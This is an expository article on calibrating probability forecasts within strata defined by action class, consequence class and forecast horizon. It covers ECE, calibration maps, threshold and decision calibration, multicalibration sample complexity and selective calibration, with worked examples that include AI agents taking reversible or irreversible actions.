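# Calibration of predicted probabilities by action, consequence and forecast horizon

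## Probability forecasts, calibration and strata

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow, a patient's death within a year, or harm from an action that a computer program is about to take. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the events happen. Its study began in meteorology and has since spread to medicine, statistics and machine learning. The usual test pools all of a forecaster's cases. A forecaster can pass it and still be badly wrong about one kind of action, the gravest outcomes or the distant future, because errors in one group of cases can cancel errors in another. Calibration by action, consequence and forecast horizon is stricter because it requires that agreement within each group.

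### What a probability forecast claims

An 80% chance of rain means that, over a long run of days with this forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them, so a single dry or wet day neither refutes nor confirms the forecast. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that the figure does not mean rain over 80% of the region or for 80% of the day.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote this explanation and reproduce an early check of the kind it calls for. In 1920 a meteorological author, Hallenbeck, sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by their stated probability and counted the rains in each bin. Fifteen forecasts fell between 40% and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability is a reliability diagram. Points on its diagonal mark forecasts that matched the record, and points above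 the diagonal mark forecasts that were too low, as Hallenbeck's were in this bin. (With only 15 forecasts, luck alone easily moves the frequency by 13 points in either direction, so this one bin proves little.)

Write *p* for the forecast and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the event happens and *Y* = 0 if it does not. The forecasts have **overall calibration** if, for every value *s* that the forecaster uses,

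$$P(Y = 1 \mid p = s) = s.$$

Forecasts are calibrated if, among all cases that receive probability *s*, the event happens in a fraction *s*. A user can weigh such a probability directly against the harm from each kind of error. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event, the best rule is to act only when the probability exceeds 80%, so the user doesn't have to find that threshold by trial and error.

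"Marginal calibration", one of several names for the condition displayed above, has two meanings in the literature. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gave the name to a match between the average forecast distribution and the long-run distribution of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, this requires only that the average forecast equal the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) traces the use of the name for the condition above to a 2023 paper by Marx and others, and shows that for yes-or-no events the 2007 property is strictly weaker. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain before every dry day and 10% before every wet one. The average forecast and the base rate are both 50%, so the forecaster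 passes the 2007 test even though the forecasts favour the wrong outcome every day. "Overall calibration" is a less ambiguous name for the stronger property, although the statistician Philip Dawid uses it for the weaker one and calls the stronger one "probability calibration".

### Calibration error and calibration maps

A reliability diagram shows many gaps, and people usually want one number. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it. With *N* cases in *M* bins, where bin *m* holds $n_m$ cases with average forecast $\bar{p}_m$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_m$,

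$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|.$$

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) sets out both this measure and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Silva Filho and colleagues compute both for 30 invented cases in five bins. One bin holds seven cases with forecasts of 0.7 or 0.8, averaging 0.77, but the event happens in only two of them. The gap in that bin is 0.48, which is the maximum calibration error. The other gaps are 0.08, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.05, and the weighted average of all five is 0.1873.

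ECE changes with the number of bins, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same binning. A forecaster who gives the base rate in every case also gets a perfect ECE of 0, even though those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The standard way to correct a model's miscalibrated scores is to apply a calibration map. This is a function, fitted on past cases that the model did not train on, that turns each raw score into a corrected probability. Histogram binning replaces each score with the frequency of the event among past cases in the same bin. Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped logistic curve with two fitted parameters, one for its steepness and one for its position. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and takes the bin boundaries from the data.

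The choice of map affects calibration. In synthetic tests by Silva Filho and colleagues, Platt scaling corrected scores that were too close to 50%, did little for scores that were too extreme, and made a small neural network's calibration worse over parts of its range. In their basic form, all three maps are also limited to using the score, so they give two cases with the same score the same probability, however different the cases are.

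### Action class, consequence class and forecast horizon

The remedy is to group forecasts by the kind of case they concern. A **stratum** is a group of cases defined before the outcomes are known. Three labels define the strata here: action, consequence and forecast horizon.

The *action class* is the kind of action taken or proposed at the time of the forecast. For example, a driver estimating the chance of an accident might be about to reverse into a parking space or overtake on a narrow road. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating software, might be about to read a file or transfer money.

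The *consequence class* records an advance judgement of how bad the outcome would be if the event happened. A traveller may be equally likely to leave an umbrella or a passport at home, but only forgetting the passport would make them miss the flight. The same action by an agent can fall into different consequence classes. For example, overwriting a file is reversible only if the file has a backup.

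The *forecast horizon* is the time, or the number of steps, between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts of rain tomorrow and rain in ten days are about the same kind of event at two horizons. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate the probability that an agent will have corrupted a database after its next command, or two hundred commands later.

These definitions require strata to be set in advance because sorting actions by their outcomes would distort the observed frequencies. If an auditor grouped together the actions that turned out to destroy data, the observed frequency of data destruction in that stratum would be 100%, and every forecast below 100% would look too low.

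**Stratified calibration** is the earlier condition with the labels added. For action class *a*, consequence class *c* and horizon *h*,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p = s,\, a,\, c,\, h) = s$$

for every stratum on a stated list. The same form appears in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), which treats it as a scale. With no extra label the condition reduces to overall calibration, and with every known feature of the case as a label it becomes calibration for each individual. Related ideas have their own names: multicalibration deals with groups that may overlap, and selective calibration with the cases that a system accepts rather than declines.

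Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that no list of groups short of all of them settles what a score means for one individual, because each individual belongs to many groups and the frequency differs between them. An irreversible payment, for example, may also be a payment to a new recipient, made on a Friday, at the request of a particular user. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu adds that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, since the cases that an imperfect predictor got wrong themselves form a group. This is correct, but picking out that group requires knowing the outcomes, which the definition of a stratum rules out. Hu's broader point still holds, because calibration within a stratum supports a claim about that stratum, and a claim about a single payment needs a reason to think that the stratum captures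 what matters about that payment. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) likewise defines group calibration for subsets chosen in advance, and then a much stronger version that covers every subset above a minimum size.

### A forecast that is right overall and wrong where it matters

A hypothetical system forecasts a 10% probability of harm before each of 1,000 actions. Nine hundred of the actions are reversible and 100 are not. Harm follows 54 of the reversible actions and 46 of the irreversible ones. A reversible harm counts as 1 unit of loss and an irreversible harm counts as 100.

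| Stratum | Actions | Forecast | Harms | Observed frequency | Gap | Loss implied by forecasts | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 900 | 10% | 54 | 6% | 4 points | 90 | 54 |
| Irreversible | 100 | 10% | 46 | 46% | 36 points | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| All actions | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 0 points | 1,090 | 4,654 |

Harm follows 100 of the 1,000 actions, exactly the 10% forecast, so overall calibration is perfect and ECE is 0. But the forecasts are miscalibrated in both strata. The average gap, weighted by the number of actions, is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 points, and the worst stratum is off by 36 points.

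The pooled figure hides this because the forecasts predict 36 too many harms among the reversible actions and 36 too few among the irreversible ones. Overall calibration requires only that these errors cancel, so it puts almost no limit on the error in a small stratum. Even if all 100 irreversible actions caused harm and none of the 900 reversible ones did, the overall harm rate would still be 10%.

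Losses do not cancel in the same way. An excess of 36 cheap harms adds 36 units to the forecast loss, and a shortfall of 36 expensive ones removes 3,600. Anyone who budgeted from the forecasts would expect a loss of 1,090 and suffer 4,654, more than four times as much. Decisions go wrong too. Suppose a human reviewer can check an action for 20 units and reliably prevent the harm. At 10% an irreversible action carries an expected loss of 10, so the check looks wasteful. At the true 46% the expected loss is 46, and checking all 100 irreversible actions would cost 2,000 and save 4,600. (Forecasts that correctly predict the average loss of the decisions based on them have a property called decision calibration.)

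A calibration map fitted to the pooled record cannot correct the probabilities within each stratum. The system gives every action the same score, 10%, so the map must assign every action the same probability, and 10% is already the value that best fits the pooled data. Correcting the probabilities requires the stratum label as well as the score.

The numbers above are invented, but writers on medical prediction describe the same failure. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which a model gives each person a risk of either 80% or 20%, and doctors treat anyone above 50%. The model is calibrated overall, but the ten men with a forecast of 80% have an actual risk of 40%, so doctors treat them even though their actual risk is below the threshold. Within each sex, the model does worse than a default policy of treating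 everyone or treating no one, and it fails in different ways for men and women. This example is also invented, so it shows that the failure can occur in a model that is calibrated overall, but not how often it does. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the case in which such a failure is hardest to notice, where the patients with miscalibrated forecasts share a particular medical history and make up a small fraction of the data, so their errors barely change the overall figure.

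### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

Calibration, whether overall or stratified, does not measure how informative a forecast is. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who ignores the weather and always announces 50%. It rains after half of these forecasts, so the forecaster has perfect overall calibration. A second forecaster, who has a crystal ball and announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, also has perfect overall calibration.

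Dawid then checks only every second day. On those days the first forecaster still says 50%, but it rains on all of them or on none, so the gap between forecast and frequency is 50 percentage points. The rival passes again. Dividing the days into strata thus reveals a miscalibration that the pooled record had hidden. Dawid requires, as the definition of a stratum does, that the days be chosen without looking at the outcomes. He regards calibration as a sanity check that can discredit forecasts but can't show that they are good.

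In Dawid's example, the forecaster who always says 50% lacks sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the other scores 0.

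In the example of the 1,000 actions, using the labels improves the same score. The constant 10% forecast scores 0.09, while a system that gives 6% for every reversible action and 46% for every irreversible one scores 0.0756. That system is calibrated in both strata and predicts the loss of 4,654 exactly. However, it gives all 900 reversible actions the same probability, so an operator cannot use it to tell which 54 of them will go wrong.

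## What calibration within strata guarantees

Overall calibration and stratified calibration can both be written as averages, because the probability of a yes-or-no event equals the average of *Y*. With *S* for the stratum, the two conditions are

$$E[Y \mid p] = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[Y \mid p, S] = p.$$

The second condition implies the first. Averaging it over all the strata in which a forecast *p* occurs gives

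$$E[Y \mid p] = E\bigl[\,E[Y \mid p, S] \,\bigm|\, p\,\bigr] = E[p \mid p] = p.$$

The same averaging works for any merger of strata, so forecasts that are calibrated for every combination of action, consequence and horizon are also calibrated within each action class and within each horizon.

The reverse does not hold, even for an auditor who checks every label separately. Suppose a system forecasts a 10% probability of harm for every action, and its actions divide equally among four cells with these true frequencies of harm:

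| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 5% | 15% |
| Irreversible | 15% | 5% |

A 10% forecast of harm matches the actual rate for reversible actions, irreversible actions, the short horizon and the long horizon, so it passes all four calibration checks. But it is wrong by 5 percentage points for every combination of reversibility and horizon.

### The inequality between overall and stratified error

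ECE without bins is the average of |E[*Y* | *p*] − *p*| over all cases. Let $\mathrm{ECE}_s$ be the same quantity computed inside stratum *s*, and let $\pi_s$ be that stratum's share of the cases. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \sum_s \pi_s\, \mathrm{ECE}_s.$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function such as the absolute value, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. Let $b(p,S) = E[Y \mid p, S] - p$ be the bias at forecast *p* in stratum *S*. Averaged over the strata, it equals E[*Y* | *p*] − *p*, so

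$$\bigl|E[Y \mid p] - p\bigr| = \bigl|E[b(p,S) \mid p]\bigr| \le E\bigl[\,|b(p,S)| \,\bigm|\, p\,\bigr].$$

Averaging both sides over *p* gives ECE on the left and the weighted sum of the stratum errors on the right.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if no two strata have biases of opposite sign at the same forecast value. The difference therefore measures how much error cancels in the pooled figure. The inequality also holds for binned ECE if every stratum uses the same bins. In a small sample, part of the difference is noise, because taking absolute values separately in each stratum and bin also stops chance deviations from cancelling.

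The average on the right can still be small when one stratum has a large error, because it weights each stratum by its size. If the average is $\bar\varepsilon$, the error in a stratum with share $\pi_s$ can be as large as $\bar\varepsilon/\pi_s$. Suppose irreversible transfers make up 0.5% of an agent's actions and its forecasts for them are 60 points too low, while every other forecast is perfect. The average error within strata is then only 0.3 points. Reporting the largest $\mathrm{ECE}_s$ would reveal the 60-point error, if the smallest stratum has enough cases to measure its calibration.

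### Bias multiplied by cost

Errors in probability matter through the losses they conceal. Let $c_s$ be the loss when harm occurs in stratum *s*, and let $b_s = E[Y - p \mid S = s]$ be the average bias there. If every action goes ahead, the true loss per action exceeds the predicted loss by

$$\sum_s \pi_s\, c_s\, b_s.$$

Each stratum contributes its share times its cost times its bias, and these contributions add up to the shortfall of 3,564 units in the earlier example of 1,000 actions. A small bias can dominate this sum when the stratum's cost is high. A stratum with 0.1% of the actions, a cost of 10,000 and a bias of 1 point adds 0.1 to the loss per action, while one with 90% of the actions, a cost of 1 and a bias of 10 points adds 0.09.

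Overall calibration makes $\sum_s \pi_s b_s$ equal to zero, so subtracting the average cost $\bar c$ from every $c_s$ doesn't change the error. The error is therefore $\sum_s \pi_s (c_s - \bar c)\, b_s$, the covariance between cost and bias. Overall calibration is enough to predict the total loss correctly if all harms cost the same, or if the forecaster's bias is uncorrelated with cost. It is not enough when forecasts of harm are too low in the strata where harm costs more.

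Operators usually allow some actions and block others, and then the bias that matters is the bias among the allowed actions. A stratum can have zero average bias and still have forecasts that are too low below the operator's threshold and too high above it. Let $d(p,S)$ equal 1 if the operator's rule allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. The error in the predicted loss is

$$E\bigl[c_S\, d(p,S)\, b(p,S)\bigr],$$

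which is at most $\sum_s \pi_s c_s\,\mathrm{ECE}_s$ in absolute value. Under stratified calibration $b(p,S)$ is zero everywhere, so the predicted loss is exact for every rule that uses only the forecast and the stratum. The natural rule is then also the best of them. If an action is worth *g* to the operator, its expected gain given *p* and *S* is exactly $g - c_S\,p$, and the operator should allow it when that is positive.

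### Threshold calibration

In 2021, two papers by overlapping teams reversed the reasoning by starting from the decisions people would base on a forecast and deriving the groups within which it must be calibrated.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, covers forecasts of a quantity. In its example, a hospital predicts how long each current patient will stay, and schedules a new patient if the current one is likely to leave within, say, three days. The forecast for patient *x* is a distribution function *h*[*x*], where *h*[*x*](*y*) is the forecast probability of a stay of at most *y* days. The usual condition, average calibration, requires 10% of true stays to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts, 50% below the 50th, and so on. This condition pools all patients, so errors for long and short stays can cancel.

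A threshold rule compares *h*[*x*]($y_0$), the forecast probability of leaving by day $y_0$, with some level α, and so splits the patients into two groups. Threshold calibration requires average calibration in the group at or below α, for every choice of $y_0$ and α:

$$\Pr\bigl[h[X](Y) \le c \,\bigm|\, h[X](y_0) \le \alpha\bigr] = c \quad \text{for all } c \in [0,1].$$

Here *h*[*X*](*Y*) is the percentile of the forecast at which the true stay fell. If the condition holds for every α, it also holds in the groups above α. The forecasts define these groups, so nobody has to label them.

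The reliability gap is the absolute difference between the average loss computed from the forecasts and the true average loss. Sahoo and colleagues prove that threshold calibration is necessary and sufficient for this gap to be zero under every threshold rule and every loss that depends only on the action and on which side of the cutoff the outcome falls. For such losses, the average loss is a weighted sum of the rates of false positives and false negatives. Threshold calibration makes the forecast rates of both errors correct, so the sum is correct whatever the weights. The hospital can therefore calculate a scheduling rule's average loss before any patient leaves, whether an empty bed or a double booking is the worse mistake.

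Their recalibration algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find the cutoff and level at which the calibration error is largest.
2. Split the cases into the two groups that this rule creates.
3. Fit a separate calibration map to each group by isotonic regression.
4. Apply both maps and measure the error again, stopping once the largest error is at most ε.

Each round reduces the squared distance between the forecasts and the true distributions by at least ε², so the number of rounds is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε². The proof assumes exact knowledge of the calibration error. With a finite data set, the guarantee covers only the data used for recalibration, and performance on new cases has to be measured experimentally.

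In one such experiment, the team trained a neural network on the hospital database MIMIC-III to predict length of stay from laboratory values at admission. They ran six random trials, simulating decision-makers with 50 cutoffs and 50 ratios between the losses from a false positive and a false negative. The two losses always summed to 10, and one of them made up 5% to 95% of the total. Threshold recalibration reduced the reliability gap more than any alternative did, both here and on a benchmark of protein data, where average recalibration widened the gap at some cutoffs. The loss from the decisions stayed about the same, so the benefit was a more accurate estimate of that loss.

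The same experiments included distribution calibration, a stronger condition that requires calibration among all cases with an identical forecast distribution. In theory, it also guarantees a gap of zero. But with a flexible family of forecasts, enforcing it increased both the gap and the loss, probably because too few cases had similar forecasts for the correction to work on new data.

### Decision calibration

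Zhao, Kim and colleagues, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, treated outcomes with several categories, such as seven kinds of skin lesion. A forecast $\hat p(x)$ is then a list of probabilities, one for each category. A decision-maker has a loss function ℓ, giving the loss for each pair of outcome and action, and a rule δ that turns a forecast into an action. Forecasts have decision calibration for a set of losses and rules if

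$$E\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr] = E\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr]$$

for every loss and rule in the set, where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast and *Y* is the real one. The left side is the loss that the decision-maker can compute in advance, and the right side is the loss that follows.

Accurate loss prediction is thus part of the definition, and it implies a second guarantee. A decision-maker who picks the action with the lowest predicted loss has a predicted loss no higher than that of anyone following a rule suited to a different loss function in the set. Both predictions are correct, so the true loss is no higher either. The decision-maker therefore has no reason to act as if their loss function were different.

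The strength of decision calibration depends on the set of losses. If the only choice is between naming a category and declining at a fixed loss, decision calibration reduces to a common, weak check that the top category is right as often as its probability implies. If the set contains every possible loss, it becomes calibration for each distinct list of probabilities, which can require an amount of data exponential in the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues chose an intermediate set, which contains every loss function with at most *K* actions.

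A decision-maker with *K* actions divides the space of forecasts into *K* regions, one for each action. The algorithm searches for the division in which forecasts and outcomes differ most on average, adds each region's average difference to the forecasts in that region, and repeats. It stops after at most a constant multiple of *K*/ε² rounds, and the amount of data it needs grows polynomially in *K*, 1/ε and the number of categories.

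The team tested it on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with a network that was right about 90% of the time. They set aside about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing, and drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each. Recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap between predicted and true loss more than an established alternative did. Accuracy also rose by 0.40 ± 0.08 percentage points. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark with 1,000 categories, the method still narrowed the gap, but by less, and was more prone to overfitting.

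Two features of this result limit its use for grave consequences. The tolerance ε is relative to the size of the largest losses, so an error of 1% can still be large when the possible losses include a catastrophe. The random losses came from a normal distribution, which rarely produces one outcome thousands of times worse than the rest.

The other limit is that the loss and the rule may depend on a case only through its outcome and its forecast. A constant forecast equal to the base rate passes the test, even in the example of the 1,000 actions, because the definition does not let the loss vary with the stratum. One workaround is to make the consequence part of the outcome and forecast "reversible harm" and "irreversible harm" as separate categories. The predicted loss would then be correct, although a constant forecast would still not show which actions to check. For rules that use other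 features of the case, Zhao and colleagues point to multicalibration.

### Multicalibration and the audit-and-correct loop

Crossing twenty action classes with four consequence classes and five horizons gives 400 strata, many of them nearly empty. An operator may care more about broad groups that overlap, such as all payments, all irreversible actions and all forecasts more than a hundred steps ahead.

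Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration for groups of this kind. They were concerned about discrimination, such as a lender giving every member of a poor community the same low probability of repayment, including those who would repay. They call a predictor α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, the average true probability among members with forecast *v* is within α of *v*, for every *v*. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on each of them.

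A forecast can be calibrated on a whole group but wrong by 50 percentage points on half of it, as in Dawid's example of alternating rain. Multicalibration, which requires calibration on every group in a specified collection, rules this out if the collection includes that half.

The algorithm compares the forecasts with the observed frequency in each group at each forecast value. It corrects any forecasts that differ by more than the tolerance, then starts again, and stops when a full pass needs no corrections. Suppose an agent's actions are split equally among four kinds: irreversible payments, other irreversible actions, reversible payments and other reversible actions. Harm follows 50% of the irreversible payments and 10% of each other kind. Every forecast starts at 20%, the overall rate, and the collection contains three groups: irreversible actions, payments and all actions.

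| Group audited | Forecast | True frequency | Share of all actions | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.0050 |
| Payments | 30% | 50% | 25% | 0.0100 |
| Payments | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.0025 |
| Irreversible actions | 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.0100 |
| All actions | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.0025 |

Each correction replaces the forecast in its row with the true frequency. The first moves the forecast for irreversible actions that are not payments from 20% to 30%, further from the true 10%, and the fourth fixes this. After five corrections every forecast is right, even for irreversible payments, which were not listed as a group. That outcome depends on the numbers. In the earlier table of four cells with errors of 5 points, each group defined by a single label is already calibrated, so an auditor who checked only those groups would correct nothing.

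The loop must end because every correction improves the forecasts. Roth proves this in the draft textbook *Uncertain* for a simpler loop that corrects only each group's average forecast. Shifting the forecasts of a group with share μ by its average error Δ lowers the Brier score by exactly μΔ². The score starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if each correction lowers it by at least α, there are at most 1/α corrections. The same calculation applies to the cases in a group that share a forecast value, and gives the last column of the table.

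With real data, the true frequencies are estimated from a sample, and each correction changes which cases share a forecast. Later audits therefore depend on the results of earlier ones, and repeated use of one sample can lead to fitting its noise. To counter this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can influence the audit results. The sample size in their guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also increases as the smallest group's share shrinks, in proportion to that share raised to the power −3/2. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% multiplies the required sample size by about 32. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must grow to some extent with the number of groups for at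 least some collections of groups.

### How much data learning takes

For years nobody knew how many samples multicalibration really needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), a paper from April, settled how the number depends on the permitted error ε, up to logarithmic factors. Its measure of error is the largest, over all groups *g*, of

$$\sum_v \bigl|E\bigl[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X) = v\}\,(v - Y)\bigr]\bigr|,$$

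where *g*(*X*) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Overall calibration needs about ε⁻² samples, because a learner can achieve it by estimating the base rate and always forecasting that. A fixed number of groups doesn't change this exponent, because |*G*| groups produce at most $2^{|G|}$ patterns of membership, and the learner can forecast the observed frequency for each pattern. Strata that don't overlap need fewer samples, since *k* of them give only *k* patterns. But when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε, about ε⁻³ samples are necessary and sufficient. At ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 samples rather than 400. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so their ratio is more informative than either number.

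The extra factor comes from cases in which the groups rule out coarse forecasts. The proof constructs about 1/ε distinct situations, with probabilities that rise in steps, and a small set of groups such that any multicalibrated predictor must get nearly every step right. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about ε⁻² samples, so estimating 1/ε of them takes about ε⁻³. This is a worst case, and easier collections of groups may need fewer samples. Earlier methods had much weaker guarantees. By the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is guaranteed to work with about ε⁻⁷ samples, or 1.28 billion at ε = 0.05.

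However, the 8,000 figure is easy to misread because the measure weights each group's error by its size. A group with a tenth of the cases can have an ECE of 50 points and still satisfy ε = 0.05. Holding that group to 5 points requires ε = 0.005, which takes 8 million samples at the same rate. One separate stratum known in advance needs far fewer samples. If it holds a tenth of the cases, about 4,000 samples would include the 400 or so needed to estimate its frequency of harm to within about 5 points.

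*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026), a follow-up from October, considers collections of groups too large to list, such as every group that a small decision tree can describe. The learner can then reach the groups only through an optimisation routine, which takes a set of weighted cases and returns the group that fits the weights best. The collection's richness is measured by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that needs about *d*/ε³ samples. A learner that can go through the groups one by one needs only about ε⁻³ + *d*ε⁻² samples, a result Okoroafor credits to Noarov and Roth. When *d* is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can use substantially fewer than *d*/ε³ samples.

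| Task | Samples needed | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | ε⁻² | 400 |
| Three overlapping groups, fixed in advance | at most 2³ε⁻² | 3,200 |
| Number of groups growing as a power of 1/ε | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Rich collection with *d* = 20, groups listed | ε⁻³ + *d*ε⁻² | 16,000 |
| Rich collection with *d* = 20, groups reached by optimisation | *d*ε⁻³ | 160,000 |

Okoroafor also shows that, for some collections, computing the multicalibration error of a given predictor is harder than learning a multicalibrated one. So an outside auditor can face a harder computation than the developer did.

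### The true probability as an objection to strata

One could object that all this machinery treats a symptom. Suppose a forecaster gives the true probability of harm given every relevant feature *X* of the case, including the features that define the strata. Then *p* = E[*Y* | *X*], and because *X* determines both *p* and *S*,

$$E[Y \mid p, S] = E\bigl[\,E[Y \mid X] \,\bigm|\, p, S\,\bigr] = p.$$

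Such a forecast is calibrated in every stratum definable from *X*, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about every collection of groups. On this view, developers should simply build better forecasters, and calibration within strata will follow.

The mathematics is right, but it depends on the condition about the features that define the strata. Resin and colleagues explain that a forecast that is calibrated overall is already the correct probability given the information in the forecast itself. A system that has no information about whether an action is reversible can give the correct probability for the information it does have and still be far off for irreversible actions.

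A more basic difficulty is that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that a forecast equals the true probability. Suppose no two cases have exactly the same features. Every case might have a 50% chance of harm, or half the cases might be certain to end in harm and the other half certain not to, with no pattern to which is which. A constant forecast of 50% equals the true probability in the first situation and is wrong about every case in the second. No test on a sample of distinct cases can distinguish the two, because the sample looks like a random string of harms and non-harms in both. An audit of every possible group has the same limit, since only a perfect predictor passes it, as Hu pointed out.

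The objection therefore describes a goal, and calibration on a stated list of strata is one part of it that we can test with data. Pursuing this part doesn't conflict with the full goal, because each correction in the loop above also lowers the Brier score.

If no audit can cover every group, a claim of calibration must name the groups the audit checked. In *One Probability, Two Roles*, a September preprint, Lu (2026) argues that it must also name a regime, meaning what counts as a repetition and what stays fixed between repetitions. Lu is writing about adaptive systems, where forecasts influence the actions that produce the next data, so calibration is a property of the forecaster and its environment together. For example, if an operator starts blocking every action with a forecast above 20%, the agent may turn to other actions, and the old record then describes a regime that no longer exists.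 Sahoo and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantee fails if predictions change the outcomes.

Lu's preprint, which Lu describes as a work in progress, mostly organises known results. According to one of them, even if every forecast is the correct probability given the information available at the time, the gap between forecast and observed frequency within a fixed range of forecasts is sure to vanish only if forecasts keep falling in that range indefinitely. This matters for rare strata, because an agent that overwrites a production database twice a year will not produce a long enough run of forecasts.

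## Calibration among the cases a system acts on

Many systems do not act on every forecast they make. A medical model may pass a scan to a radiologist instead of reporting a risk, and an agent may ask a person before making a payment. Users then depend on calibration among the cases the system acts on, which can be better or worse than its calibration over all cases.

The difference depends on how the system chooses. Let *g* equal 1 for a case that it accepts and 0 for one that it declines. If the rule looks only at the forecast, for instance by accepting every forecast of harm below 10%, then *g* adds nothing to what *p* already tells us, and overall calibration carries over:

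$$E[Y \mid p,\, g = 1] = E[Y \mid p] = p.$$

A rule for accepting actions can make forecasts miscalibrated among the accepted actions if it uses information other than the forecast. Suppose an agent forecasts a 10% probability of harm for every action. Half of the actions are urgent, and 16% of the urgent actions cause harm, compared with 4% of the others. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, because 10% of all the actions cause harm. If the agent accepts only urgent actions, its forecasts for those actions are 6 percentage points too low.

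### Selective calibration

A selector can also use such information to improve calibration. In the older practice of selective classification, a model declines the cases it is least sure about to be more accurate on the rest. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) argued in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that accuracy is not always what users need. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but the 30% could change the patient's care. The paper's selector therefore declines cases in which the predicted probability is unreliable. It can keep a 50% forecast if the event happens half the time.

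For a fixed model with forecast *p* = *f*(*X*), **selective calibration** requires

$$E[Y \mid f(X) = s,\; g(X) = 1] = s$$

for every value *s* that the model gives to an accepted case. The selective calibration error measures the departure from this condition:

$$\Bigl(E\bigl[\,\bigl|E[Y \mid f(X), g(X)=1] - f(X)\bigr|^q \,\bigm|\, g(X)=1\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}.$$

With *q* = 1, this is ECE without bins, computed only on the accepted cases. With *q* = 2, larger gaps count for more. The user also sets a minimum acceptance rate, because a selector that accepted almost nothing could have a very small error and still be useless.

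Fisch and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose forecast $X_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model ignores a second feature, $X_2$, which equals 1 in a fraction ξ of cases and 0 otherwise. When $X_2$ = 1, the event has probability $X_1$, but when $X_2$ = 0, its probability is $X_1$ + Δ, capped at 1. With ξ = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, a fifth of the forecasts are about 20 percentage points too low, and the overall calibration error is about 4 points. A selector that rejects every case with $X_2$ = 0 reduces the calibration error among accepted cases to zero.

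A calibration map fitted to all the scores would correct both kinds of input by the same amount. The selector separates them, but it leaves a fifth of the cases without a forecast.

### Training the selector

In practice, no single feature marks the unreliable forecasts, so the selector has to learn to recognise them. Fisch and colleagues left the forecasting model alone and trained a small neural network beside it. Its inputs include the model's confidence, its predicted class and several measures of how unusual the case is. For accepted cases *i* and *j*, the training loss contains the term

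$$(y_i - p_i)^2\,(y_j - p_j)^2\,k(p_i, p_j),$$

where *k* is largest when the two forecasts are close together. The selector thus pays a penalty for accepting pairs of similar forecasts that both missed their outcomes. A second term keeps it from rejecting everything. After training, a cutoff chosen on unlabelled cases sets the acceptance rate.

This loss is an upper bound on the error the team wanted to reduce, and the bound can be loose. A calibrated 50% forecast has zero calibration error, but its squared difference from the outcome is always 0.25. The loss therefore somewhat favors selecting confident forecasts, a bias of ordinary selective classification that the method was meant to avoid.

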